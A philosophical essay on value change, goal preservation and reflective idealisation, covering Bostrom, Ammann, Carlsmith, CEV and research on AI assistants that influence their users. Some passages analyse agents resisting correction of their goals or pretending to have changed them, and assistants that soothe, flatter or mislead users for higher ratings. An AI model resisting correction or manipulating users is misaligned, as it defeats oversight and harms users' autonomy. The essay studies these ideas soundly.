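Gallow looks for similar biases toward other things that Bostrom thought nearly all intelligent agents would seek, such as resources and self-preservation, and doesn't find them. He does find a bias toward desire preservation, because if Sia keeps her desires, her later choices will serve what she wants now. But he doesn't claim that this holds in every situation. In one of his examples, Sia wants only to press the left-hand button as often as possible. Pressing it makes her want only to press the right-hand one, and pressing the right-hand one makes her want only to press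 the left. Over ten presses, she will press the left-hand button five times if she follows her desires as they change, but never if she protects her present desire by always pressing the right-hand one.

Whether other means are worth having may also depend on whether an agent keeps its goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the example of an agent that goes from wanting as many paperclips as possible to wanting as few as possible. In his formal model of power, however, he calculates the value of a future position to an agent by assuming that it will keep maximizing the same utility function. This assumption is reasonable for studying power, but a paperclip maker that knew it was about to become a paperclip destroyer would have no reason to gather more machinery, and might do better to break what it had.

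### The timing objection

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. The goal-preservation argument relies only on means-rationality. Their objection is roughly this:

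1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. Once an agent has dropped a goal, it no longer has that goal, so means-rationality no longer requires it to take the means.
3. So an agent can drop a goal without ever failing to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

They claim only that an artificial agent that dropped its goals would not be making a mistake about means. They don't predict that artificial agents will do this.

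Their example is Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day, but she spends the day painting and never presses it. On the second day she no longer cares about the wall, so she goes for a walk. It may seem that she was never irrational, because she worked toward her goal on the first day and no longer had it on the second.

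An obvious reply is that she was irrational to decide, on the first day, not to press the button. She still wanted the wall to be blue then, and she knew it would be blue only if she pressed the button.

Southan and colleagues accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself now of means you will need later. If Marian had thrown away the second day's paint, for instance, she would have been irrational when she did it. But they think it is different when the means is the goal itself. If Marian abandons her goal, on their view, she fails to achieve it only on the second day, when she no longer has it.

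This answer isn't convincing, because failing to achieve a goal is different from failing to take the means to it. A surgeon can do everything right and still lose a patient, and a student can skip every lecture and still pass an easy exam. Means-rationality is about taking the means, and Marian failed to do that on the first day. If she had thrown away the paint that day, she still wouldn't have failed to finish the wall until the second day, but we could already have called her foolish on the first.

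The objection works better for goals that a person wants to achieve only if she still has them. Someone who plans to swim on Saturday may want to swim only if she still feels like it then. If she doesn't, skipping the swim doesn't frustrate her original desire, and she had no reason to keep herself in the mood. Marian may have wanted a blue wall in this way. But Gandhi wants people not to be murdered even if he stops minding, so he can't treat the loss of this desire as harmless.

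Another possible defence concerns what means-rationality requires. Mark Schroeder, in *Instrumental Mythology*, distinguishes a reason to take the means if you have the end from a principle that if you have the end, you have a reason to take the means. The difference is that you can comply with the first by giving up the end. So Marian might have done nothing wrong if she had stopped wanting a blue wall at the moment she decided not to press the button. But she went on wanting it for the rest of the day while neglecting a means she knew was necessary.

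One could also appeal to Sergio Tenenbaum's view, discussed in Andreou (2023), that someone may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it. For example, a novelist may have a good enough reason to take each day off and still never write the book. This view helps less with Marian, because she stops wanting the blue wall halfway through, whereas the novelist wants to write the book throughout. The reply about the first day is simpler and doesn't depend on Tenenbaum's view.

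Southan and colleagues are right that losing a goal need not involve any mistake about means. If the priest had no idea where his reading would lead, he didn't neglect anything he knew to be necessary. The goal-preservation argument also leaves out any good reasons an agent may have to give up an end. Bostrom describes a character invented by Derek Parfit who cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. He would refuse a cure offered on Monday, because after taking it he would choose the headache. Bostrom takes no position on whether this man is irrational, saying only that he need not be unintelligent. If he is irrational, then a fully rational agent in his place would take the cure, even though its present preferences favor refusing.

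### Values that don't call for guarding

The argument's second premise is that how well the future serves an agent's values depends on what the agent does later. This isn't true of every value. Suppose a woman has a rule against lying and is offered a pill that will make her happy to lie from tomorrow on. Taking the pill isn't a lie, so if her rule is only about what she does now, it gives her no reason to refuse. She does have a reason if she wants there to be as few lies as possible, or wants to be honest all her life. People who value honesty usually want more than to follow the rule today, but an artificial agent might not. If an agent cared only about today's paperclips, and could make 10 by leaving its goal unguarded but only 5 by guarding it, it would leave the goal unguarded.

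Some values allow for their own correction, but Everitt and colleagues point out that a realistic agent given the wrong utility function will resist its designers' attempts to change it. If it learns what to value by replacing one utility function with another, it will also want to stop learning.

Suppose an agent wants to do whatever its owner wants. It makes paperclips until she tells it that she would rather have staples, and then it makes staples. Its belief about what she wants has changed, but its terminal value hasn't. It has no reason to resist this kind of correction and good reason to keep listening to her. It might still resist if she tried to make it stop caring what she wants.

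The priest may have had a value like this too. Perhaps he wanted to serve God for its own sake, but also to live by convictions that could survive the best arguments against them. Reading the books would have served the second value but put the first at risk, so he would have had to decide which mattered more to him. Bostrom also mentions agents with a terminal value about their own values, such as wanting to become compassionate. An agent like that would gladly take a pill that made it care about others.

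People may not know what their terminal values are, either. Bostrom suggests this is often why they seem happy to let those values drift. Suppose a medical student believes she wants to be a surgeon for its own sake, and a clinic offers to make this desire permanent. If all she has ever wanted is her father's approval, the treatment would give her a new terminal value instead of preserving an old one. While she is unsure, she has a reason to put off the treatment and find out more. But she would still want to protect whatever she does care about, so her uncertainty is not a reason to let her values change at random.

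### When a change serves the old values

Changing its goal can also serve an agent's present goal. Suppose the paperclip maker's owner will switch it off tonight unless it accepts the goal of making both paperclips and staples. With the new goal, it would make 6 clips a day for the remaining nine days. By its present goal, accepting is worth 10 + 9 × 6 = 64 clips and refusing is worth 10, so it should accept. The chess robot that resists learning checkers should give in for the same reason if its owner would otherwise scrap it. Self-Aware Systems describes similar bargains, in which a very poor system might take payment to promote a marketer's products, or a system defeated in war might accept new goals that keep some of its old ones.

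Bostrom adds that an agent may lose good deals if others can't trust it to keep its side of the bargain. It could fix this by coming to value keeping its commitments for their own sake, and letting others check that it does. Or suppose that someone threatens to melt the agent's paperclips unless it pays a ransom. If it came to value never giving in to blackmail more than it values paperclips, and everybody could see this, there would be no point in threatening it. These gains depend on others being able to see what the agent values. If they can't, the agent will often serve its present goal better by only pretending to have changed. Bostrom also mentions a less strategic case, in which some part of a utility function takes a lot of memory to store and will almost never make a difference, so the agent does better to delete it.

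All these agents let a value change because their present values favour the change, so they are acting on the argument's first premise. The same may be true of some people who decide to have children. Bostrom suggests that such a person might want to become someone who cares about another person for that other person's own sake, or want the experiences of a parent and accept the change in values that comes with them. Leah now values parenthood at 2 and childlessness at 8. If such wishes added more than 6 to the value of parenthood, she could choose to have a child without giving her future self any weight.

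None of these exceptions need apply to the woman whose sect trained her to want to stop longing for her sister. Suppose she now wants this for its own sake, and finds the letters the leaders hid from her. She expects that reading them would revive the longing and make her glad to have it back. Given what she now wants most, she should burn them unread, just as Gandhi should refuse the pill. The argument supports protecting present values in both cases because its premises concern only what an agent values now, not how it came to value it.

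## Which changes of value are legitimate

In one of Aesop's fables, a fox fails to reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. He changes his mind about how they taste, but suppose instead that he stops wanting grapes. He is now content, and if all that matters is that he gets what he wants, nothing has gone wrong.

The philosopher Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that something has gone wrong when the fox in the fable stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. The fox has an adaptive preference, which is a preference that has shifted, usually without the person noticing, to fit the options available. Elster thought that such preferences are not autonomous, because an unconscious drive to avoid frustration produces them. He contrasted this with character planning, in which someone deliberately tries to want what he can have. For example, a runner who has ruined his knee might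 take up swimming and work at enjoying it.

It isn't obvious why an unconscious cause should make a preference less autonomous. A woman may like the smell of old books without realising that her childhood reading gave her the taste, and there is nothing wrong with it. Ben Colburn argued in "Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences" (2011) that adaptive preferences depend on covert influence, which works only if the person is unaware of it. If the fox in Aesop's fable noticed that he had gone off grapes just because he couldn't reach them, the change would stop consoling him. The woman could learn where her taste came from and still enjoy the smell as much as before.

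Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worried that people who live in deprivation adapt their preferences to the few options they have. A woman whose family never let her study might sincerely say that she doesn't want to, but that doesn't show that she has lost nothing. Her preference isn't adaptive just because it fits her options, since some women with every opportunity don't want to study either. We would learn more about whether it is adaptive by offering her a place at a college.

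Colburn's account covers only influence that has to stay hidden to work. If a sect openly told its recruits that it would keep them awake until they agreed with it, they would know what was changing their minds but would still have grounds for complaint.

### Two ways to come to love jazz

We can call a value change legitimate if the person has no good reason to reject the process that produced it, whatever values result. Ammann (2023) argued in *1. Premise one* that people's values do change, and went on to propose a criterion for when a change is legitimate.

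Ammann imagines two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects that his friend hears something in the music that he doesn't. He listens attentively for several weeks, goes to more concerts, and gradually comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Daniel's change seems legitimate and Elsa's doesn't, though they end up with the same value. Ammann suggests that the difference lies in how much each person determined the process, and in whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

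The criterion allows intermediate cases. In one such case, Finley becomes obsessed with jazz after a video service keeps recommending clips about it. Nobody forced Finley to watch, but Finley didn't set out to learn about jazz, and such services can be hard to stop using.

Antidepressants are a harder test. Suppose a depressed man no longer wants to see his friends, and after six weeks on the pills he wants to see them again. The pills gave him no reason to value his friends, and they would have worked whether or not he understood them. If only reasons could change values legitimately, he would have grounds to reject the change. The criterion better explains why he has no such grounds. He chose to take the pills, knew roughly what they would do, and can stop taking them.

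His ability to stop is a weaker safeguard than it seems, though, because the pills have already changed the man who decides whether to go on taking them. Elsa, too, may be free to leave the cult but no longer want to. A change can also be legitimate even if the person can't stop it. An addict might choose to give up control of the process by checking into a clinic and asking the staff not to let him out for a month.

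Read strictly, the requirement that people direct their own changes of value makes every upbringing illegitimate, because a four-year-old can't direct the process that forms her values. Ammann doubts that children already have values of their own, which would let us defend good parenting as only helping those values emerge. For example, a child who hates violence could become a pacifist, or could come to think that the state needs a monopoly on force to keep the peace.

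A more plausible standard is whether an upbringing leaves the child able to question what she was taught. Two families might each raise a daughter in their religion. One lets her read what she likes and argue at dinner, while the other takes her out of school and tells her that doubters go to hell. The daughters may end up with the same faith, but the second has a much stronger complaint about her upbringing.

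Finally, a change can be welcome even though someone imposed it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to lose his craving. Suppose his brother ends it by secretly putting a drug in his coffee, and the addict is delighted when he finds out. He had no control over the process, so the change fails the criterion, and he could reasonably be angry at his brother. But it would be absurd for him to try to get the craving back. Finding out that a value came from an illegitimate process is a reason to re-examine it, but sometimes the person should keep it.

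Ammann accepts that her criterion would forbid even pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, unless they all had a way to back out.

### Asking the person

Perhaps we could avoid judging processes by asking people whether they approve of the change. The answers depend on when we ask:

| Change | Approves beforehand? | Approves afterwards? | Directed the process? |
|---|---|---|---|
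| The priest reads his way out of his faith | No | Yes | Yes |
| A sect trains a woman to reject her longing for her sister | No | Yes | No |
| A brother secretly cures an addict | Yes | Yes | No |

Requiring approval beforehand correctly rules out what the sect did to the woman's values, but it also rules out the change that books made in the priest's and Huck's coming to believe that he was right to help Jim. Like the goal-preservation argument, this standard protects whatever values a person starts with, including values that someone else has already manipulated. It also requires people to judge changes they can't yet imagine. A six-year-old asked whether she would like to become interested in romance will probably say no.

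Judging a change by whether the person approves of it afterwards gives a better result for the priest and the six-year-old. But it has the same weakness as Frankfurt's appeal to satisfaction, because successful indoctrination passes both tests. Waiting longer before asking the woman in the sect whether she approves helps only if the training wears off.

Requiring approval both before and after a change rules out what the sect did, but it also rules out the priest's loss of faith and allows the brother to drug the coffee. A patient sect could also get around the requirement by making the change gradually. The woman used to see her sister every week. The leaders suggest every other week, so that she can rest, and she agrees and is glad of the rest. Then they suggest once a month, later only at Christmas, and finally not at all. She might approve of every step both before and after taking it,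 though she would have been appalled if anyone had proposed the whole change at the start.

A standard based only on approval before and after the change can't judge both the priest's case and the woman's correctly, because the two people give the same answers. To tell the cases apart, we have to look at how the changes came about.

We are back to judging the process, but it can be hard to say which processes are good. Monks may also go short of sleep, repeat the same words for hours and see little of their families, and many of them chose this life knowing what it involved. A great speaker may persuade people with rhythm as much as with reasons. If we call a process bad because it tends to produce values we dislike, we are judging the values rather than the process. A good process can also lead to bad values. A man might read widely, listen to his critics and conclude that he should never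 pity anyone. Some changes, such as Ruth's after she hit her head on a cupboard door, happen without anyone deciding on them. Ammann doesn't claim that every change must be either legitimate or illegitimate, and Ruth's may be neither.

The process standard is still the best of the four, because it is the only one that distinguishes the priest's case from the woman's. Approval is useful evidence about the process. If the woman left the sect, slept properly, read her sister's letters and still approved of what had happened to her, her approval would count for much more than it did while the leaders were hiding the letters.

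### When an assistant can change its user

AI systems that try to give people what they want face the same problem, because they can change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In the usual model, a fixed reward function scores each of the system's actions. In theirs, the reward function depends on the person's cognitive state, which the system's actions can change. The same person may therefore score the same action differently in different states, and the designers have to decide which score counts.

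Their opening example is Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Designers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It has learned that soothing her worries achieves this better than encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her. She ends up eating badly and truly satisfied, an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

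Suppose she scores a week with the assistant as follows, and a week in which it does nothing as 0:

| | Encouragement and healthy food | Reassurance and fast food |
|---|---|---|
| Alice at the start | 4 | −5 |
| Alice once reassured | −8 | 8 |

One week of reassurance permanently changes Alice's values. Over ten weeks, encouragement scores 10 × 4 = 40, since it never changes her values. Reassurance scores 10 × (−5) = −50 if we judge every week by her original values, −5 + 9 × 8 = 67 if we judge each week by the values she has when it begins, and 10 × 8 = 80 if we judge every week by her final values. So the assistant should encourage her under the first method and reassure her under the other two.

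We could also forbid the assistant to do anything that either version of Alice would consider worse than doing nothing. This rules out both plans and every mixture of them, so the assistant has to leave her alone.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight notions of what it would mean for a system to be aligned with a changing person, and found a problem with each:

| Notion | Who judges each moment | Problem |
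|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in the values they started with |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the system | Can't help them to improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time | The person at that moment, but the system may not alter how they would have changed | Often allows only inaction |
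| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Still favours clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | Whichever version the designers choose | Designers have to know which version is right |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may be worse off than with no system | Often allows only inaction |

Judging by a person's initial values can also trap them in a life they hate. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that served his initial values would push him into poetry and keep him there, even after his values had changed and he was miserable.

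Real systems have these problems too. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time most closely resemble the real-time reward case. They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to final reward, because people rate an answer after it has affected them. A chatbot can therefore earn a better rating by flattering the rater or hiding information.

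Another pair of examples suggests that a better formula would not solve the problem. Bob doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. He scores this at −100 and scores being left alone at 10. If the system shows him some, he becomes a believer and scores seeing more of them at 100. Over three steps, converting him yields −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 in real-time reward, compared with 30 for leaving him alone. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise. Once it has done so, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges. Carroll and colleagues give her the same numbers as Bob. Many people would forgive the trainer but not the system that converted Bob, and a formula that uses only the numbers cannot distinguish the two cases.

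A defender of such formulas could say that the model leaves out something relevant and that we should add it. The authors agree that the model is incomplete, but they think including everything that matters would be very hard in practice. One omission is that Bob and Diana can score what the system does but can't separately score the change in themselves, so the model can't directly represent second-order desires, such as Diana's possible wish to be someone who wants to exercise.

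The model also does not distinguish changes of belief from changes of value, because a cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The assistant might have misled Alice about fast food, or she might know the risks and no longer mind them.

This difference matters in Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024). *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that preferences can change through adaptation, drift, learning, reflection or deliberate effort. It suggests that an assistant could handle some of these changes by serving informed preferences, meaning what its user would want if she knew more or had thought harder. If Alice is misinformed, her informed preference is still for healthy food, and the assistant shouldn't soothe her. But if she has stopped caring about her health while knowing all the facts, her informed preferences have changed too. Her old and new preferences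 are equally informed, so this method can't choose between them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think an assistant should just serve a user's current preferences, because it might then manipulate those preferences. They also have doubts about Pettigrew's averaging, which doesn't specify the weights or account for the user being one person with one life to lead. They propose that a general-purpose assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

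People who disagree about diet might agree, for example, that an assistant should remind Alice of her earlier request, order the burger if she insists, and never calm her fears just to make her easier to please. They wouldn't have to decide which Alice was right. This approach seems more promising than choosing one of the eight formulas, because when we ask whether a change is legitimate, we often want to know what others may do to change someone. But the negotiators would still have to decide what counts as undue influence, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how.

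### Value judgements in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, January 2026) tried to measure undue influence in a sample of 1.5 million conversations that people had with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. One language model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To check the stronger model, the researchers compared 350 of its ratings with a person's. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time.

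They looked for risks that the chatbot would distort a user's beliefs about reality, value judgements, or actions. Distorted value judgements are the closest of these to value change. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 conversations in the sample carried a severe risk of them. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have at least 10,000 such conversations daily. Typically, users asked for verdicts on people in their lives, the chatbot called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", and the users accepted this without much argument.

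Sharma and colleagues separate distortion from ordinary moral learning by considering whether the user or the chatbot makes the judgement. In one of their examples, a user asks over ten messages what a good person would do for a friend in an abusive relationship. The chatbot asks what matters most to the user, who thinks it through and reaches a conclusion. They rate the distortion here as "none". In another, a user wants to study art, but his parents want him to study engineering. The chatbot tells him his parents are right and he should listen to them. They rate this as "moderate" after a single exchange, because the chatbot gave a confident verdict on such an important choice. They rate distortion as "severe" when users turn to the chatbot for nearly all their moral judgements and trust it over themselves.

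This is a process standard, similar to Ammann's, and it has some of the same difficulties. The scheme could count trusting a wise adviser's verdict as a risk even when the person has good reason to trust it. It also doesn't usually count a chatbot merely agreeing with a judgement the user has already expressed. But if a chatbot agrees every night for a month with a woman who is annoyed with her sister, her annoyance could harden into something she would never have reached alone.

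The ratings show only that a conversation could distort someone's values. Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that this had happened, such as expressions of regret, and found no cases involving value judgements in the main sample. They point out that this doesn't show there were none. Users may not return to the same conversation to express regret, and may not realise that anything has happened. A method that relies on regret will miss people whose values were distorted but who approve of the result, and those cases are what make approval afterwards a bad standard. To detect them, researchers would have to measure people's values before and after they talk to a chatbot.

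In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds of distortion got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Conversations with signs that a user's value judgements had actually been distorted got a much lower share than average, but those signs often included regret, so we would expect low ratings. That result is also less reliable because the researchers had no confirmed cases to test their method of detecting this kind of distortion.

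The high ratings don't prove that users like being influenced. The same people might have rated a more careful answer just as highly, and people who want a verdict may be easier to please. But a developer who treated a thumbs up as proof of a good answer would be relying on approval given afterwards, often only minutes later. Sharma and colleagues tested a model of the kind developers use to score answers during training, on 360 prompts written to get a chatbot to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the answers the model scored highest didn't much change how often such responses occurred.

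## Values that are stable under reflection

A person can acquire a value legitimately and still give it up after more thought. Many philosophers have therefore looked for values that a person would keep however much she learned and reflected. If the priest has any such values, they seem to represent what he really cares about better than what he happens to want now.

Let s be all of a person's values at some time, and let R be a specified process of reflection that takes a set of values and returns a possibly revised set. Her values are stable under reflection if R(s) = s, which makes s a fixed point of R. Suppose R consists of picturing in detail each thing she wants and dropping any desire that fades when she does. If she wanted to live on a remote island until she pictured the fourth day of a storm, her values were not stable. Her remaining values are stable if she pictures everything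 she still wants and goes on wanting all of it.

An agent can preserve values that are unstable. If the priest had left his books shut, he might have gone on wanting to serve God until he died, but the desire would still have been unstable, because reading the books would have ended it. Conversely, a pacifist who seeks out the best arguments for war and remains a pacifist has values that are stable under that process, though she did nothing to guard them.

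Whether a value is stable under reflection depends on the process of reflection. If the process is to do nothing, everyone's values are stable. For some people, reflection may never settle on an answer. For example, a man might want company whenever he reflects on solitude, and solitude whenever he reflects on company. So anyone who appeals to stable values has to say what the process is and why its results should count.

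### Fitting principles to judgements

The best-known process is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. A person starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. She then looks for general principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises one or the other, and she continues until her principles and judgements agree.

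Suppose a doctor judges that she shouldn't lie to a dying patient, even to comfort him, but is also drawn to the principle that she should do whatever makes people happiest. She could decide that the lie would be right after all, or she could restrict the principle to cases in which she deceives nobody. In a narrow equilibrium, she would keep her initial judgements almost intact and choose principles to fit them. In a wide equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, she would also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from subjects such as psychology and economics, and any of her judgements could change as a result.

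Ideally, a person seeking reflective equilibrium would consider every plausible principle and every argument for it, but Rawls doubted that anyone could do this. People reach equilibrium only with respect to the arguments they have encountered, so a new argument might upset it.

The outcome of reflection also depends on the judgements a person starts with. Rawls would set aside any that the person makes hesitantly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who feels some pull toward equality and liberty but has little confidence in it. If he discards his hesitant judgements at the outset, he loses some that reflection might have strengthened.

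### Wanting with full information

Other theories begin with the fact that people often want things out of ignorance. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) gives the example of someone who wants to see a man hanged, but would stop wanting it if they learned that the man is the defence attorney and not the accused.

That desire is a derived one, but Richard Brandt applied a similar test to desires in general. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he called a desire rational if it would survive the person repeatedly and vividly bringing the relevant facts to mind. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want. In an essay on the forum LessWrong, crazy88 and a co-author explain why this differs from what the informed version would want for itself. Someone going to the cinema should look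 up when the film starts. A fully informed version of him already knows, so it has no desire to look, but it would still want him to.

Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls this informed version the Ideal Advisor and doubts that there could be one. Some choices, such as that between a religious and a secular life, are choices about what kind of person to become. Norlin (1995) explains the difficulty in a review of the article. Someone who tries liquorice and then peach ice cream has the same tastes throughout, so she can compare the two. It is harder to compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of resolute obtuseness, because she must already be a certain sort of person to appreciate either one fully. An Advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own from which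 to prefer one.

The philosopher David Sobel considered a way around this in 1994. The adviser could live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all its memories at the end. Sobel objected that remembering a life among hundreds of others may be very different from living it, and that the procedure might drive the adviser mad. The adviser might also see its ordinary self as we might see ourselves after severe brain damage, and conclude that this self would be better off dead.

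The LessWrong essay replaces the single adviser with a parliament, an idea it takes from Bostrom. Versions of the person who have developed along different paths vote and trade with one another, so nobody has to remember every life. But no member can compare its life with all the others, and the result depends on which versions are included. If most of the possible lives would drive the person mad, most members of a parliament chosen at random would be mad. The essay recommends the parliament only as a way of estimating what someone values, for which rough accuracy may be enough.

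Norlin suggests, more modestly, that the adviser need only know everything the person herself is capable of knowing. This seems the best of the replies. It means giving up on an adviser who could rank every possible life, but this one could still warn her that she is about to hang the wrong man.

Rosati also argued that people may not care what their advisers want. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how this feels to them, her adviser must empathise with them, and it will then want her to stop. But if she lacks empathy, she may not care what it wants. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* answers a related argument of Rosati's by counting people's ideals among their motives. If the woman would like to be a kind friend, the advice appeals to something she already cares about, but the reply doesn't help if she has no such ideal.

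### Bringing the orders into line

The philosopher Robert Nozick listed 23 constraints on rational preferences in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). They include the standard requirements of decision theory but go well beyond them. For example, he thought it irrational to prefer being dead for no reason, since making choices requires being alive. He also considered how preferences of different orders fit together. A smoker who prefers not to prefer smoking lacks what Nozick called rational integration.

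The psychologist Keith Stanovich described how someone might bring their preferences into agreement, in a passage that *Stanovich on CEV* reproduces. In his example, John prefers to smoke but wishes he preferred not to. He can ask himself which preference matters more to him. If he cares more about the second-order one, he has ratified it, and he may go to a clinic and stay out of smoky bars. If he cares more about smoking, he probably won't try very hard to stop, and he may eventually stop wishing that he didn't want to smoke. His preferences may end up in agreement either way, whether because he has lost his taste for smoking or because he has become content to smoke.

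Stanovich didn't treat the highest-order preference as final. He compared the process to Otto Neurath's image of sailors who repair a boat at sea by standing on some planks while they replace others. John can use any of his preferences to criticise the rest, but the one he relies on may itself be flawed. The woman in the sect could make her desires consistent by giving up either her longing for her sister or her wish to be rid of that longing, and she can't choose between them on the basis of integration alone.

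### Extrapolated volition

The most ambitious process of this kind comes from work on artificial intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a superintelligent system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together.

Yudkowsky illustrates the idea with a man called Fred. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense he wants box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Fred also wants to kill Steve. He says this is because Steve hurts people, but the real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had ever wanted Steve dead. Yudkowsky concludes that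 killing Steve would not help Fred.

The proposal also applies a stability test to the process itself. Before relying on one of a person's desires, the system would check whether that person wants it to count the desire. The process could also rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

Yudkowsky suggested three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable it is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. As these increase, the system should become reluctant to pursue goals on people's behalf well before it stops heeding warnings. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably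 a good reason to stop people from destroying the world's cheesecakes, but perhaps not a good reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake.

Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, the system should leave options open. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, it should stop and call a programmer rather than guess. Yudkowsky's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* likewise limits the system to what most existing people would predictably want in common.

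### An adviser too strange to trust

In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) asks what he would be like if he were fully informed. No human brain could hold all the relevant facts, so he imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny, mirror-like machines. Galaxy Joe says this is a bit like happiness, but he can't explain its appeal to anyone with a human brain. Ordinary Joe would rather create a world of happy puppies, and galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake.

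By hypothesis, Joe would agree if he went through the process of reflection. But we could also turn an ant into a being with a galaxy-sized brain, and few people would ask that being what the ant should want. It is hard to say why the human case is different.

One reply is to idealise less. Carlsmith often imagines a ghostly version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and observe other people's lives up close, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts the ghost because he can understand it. If he lets it copy itself, redesign its mind and found a civilisation, his trust weakens as its descendants become harder to recognise. Yudkowsky's measure of distance rests on the same idea. Both are sensible ways to decide how far to defer to an idealised self, but under both, a person's present understanding limits the authority of a self that is supposed to know better.

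### What justifies the process

Carlsmith also describes a novel that contains no false statements or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Suppose an altruist learns that it would convert her too. If R includes reading the novel, her altruism is unstable. She now thinks of the novel as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it she would say it gave her insight. To decide whether R should include it, she needs a reason to trust one process over another.

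David Enoch argued in "Why Idealize?" (2005) that people who think values depend on desires have no reason to treat better-informed desires as more accurate. We put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if things are valuable only because people want them, there seems to be no correct answer for better-informed desires to get closer to.

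In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) replies that information lets a person's desires respond to what the options are really like. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream she likes best should rinse her mouth between flavours. Rinsing makes sense even if which flavour is best for her depends only on how much she likes each one.

This is a good reason to include information in R, but it doesn't justify everything people include. Carlsmith asks why we should trust what someone wants when she is calm over what she wants when she is emotional, and how much weight she should give to simple principles. Facts about the world don't seem to settle these questions. She could use whichever process she now favours, but she may be torn between several, and the one she favours could be a mistake. She could use the process she would favour after reflecting, but then she has to say how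 she would reflect. Endorsing the process after going through it isn't enough either, because successful indoctrination would also pass that test.

Perhaps the choice of reflective process matters less than it seems, because many reasonable processes might lead to similar values. Even those that lead to different values might agree about a good deal. For example, hardly any plausible version of Carlsmith would devote his life to eating bricks. Where they disagree, he thinks people have to decide for themselves which hypothetical selves to listen to.

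That seems right, and it means that the outcome of a process is more like advice than a verdict. A person with settled values may have less reason to take that advice than someone with no firm view about what matters, who loses little by adopting the values a careful process leads to. The altruist would be giving up values she already holds, and the fact that a novel would convert her is a weak reason to do so.

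### How two people's reflections can end differently

Rawls accepted that even one person may have no unique equilibrium, and that the course of reflection could affect where he ends up. A simple example shows how. Tomas values both loyalty to his family and impartiality between people. Call this state s0. There are two arguments he might hear:

- **Argument A** starts from loyalty. To love people is to put them first, so someone who is truly impartial loves nobody. Tomas should stop trying to be impartial.
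- **Argument B** starts from impartiality. Nobody's needs matter more because of whose relative they are, so loyalty to one's family is a bias. Tomas should try to overcome it.

At s0 he accepts the premises of both arguments, so whichever he hears first will persuade him. If he hears A, he gives up impartiality and moves to s1. B no longer persuades him, because it starts from a value he has dropped. If he hears B first, he gives up loyalty and moves to s2, where A has no hold on him:

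| Order | After the first argument | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | s1: loyalty only | s1 |
| B, then A | s2: impartiality only | s2 |

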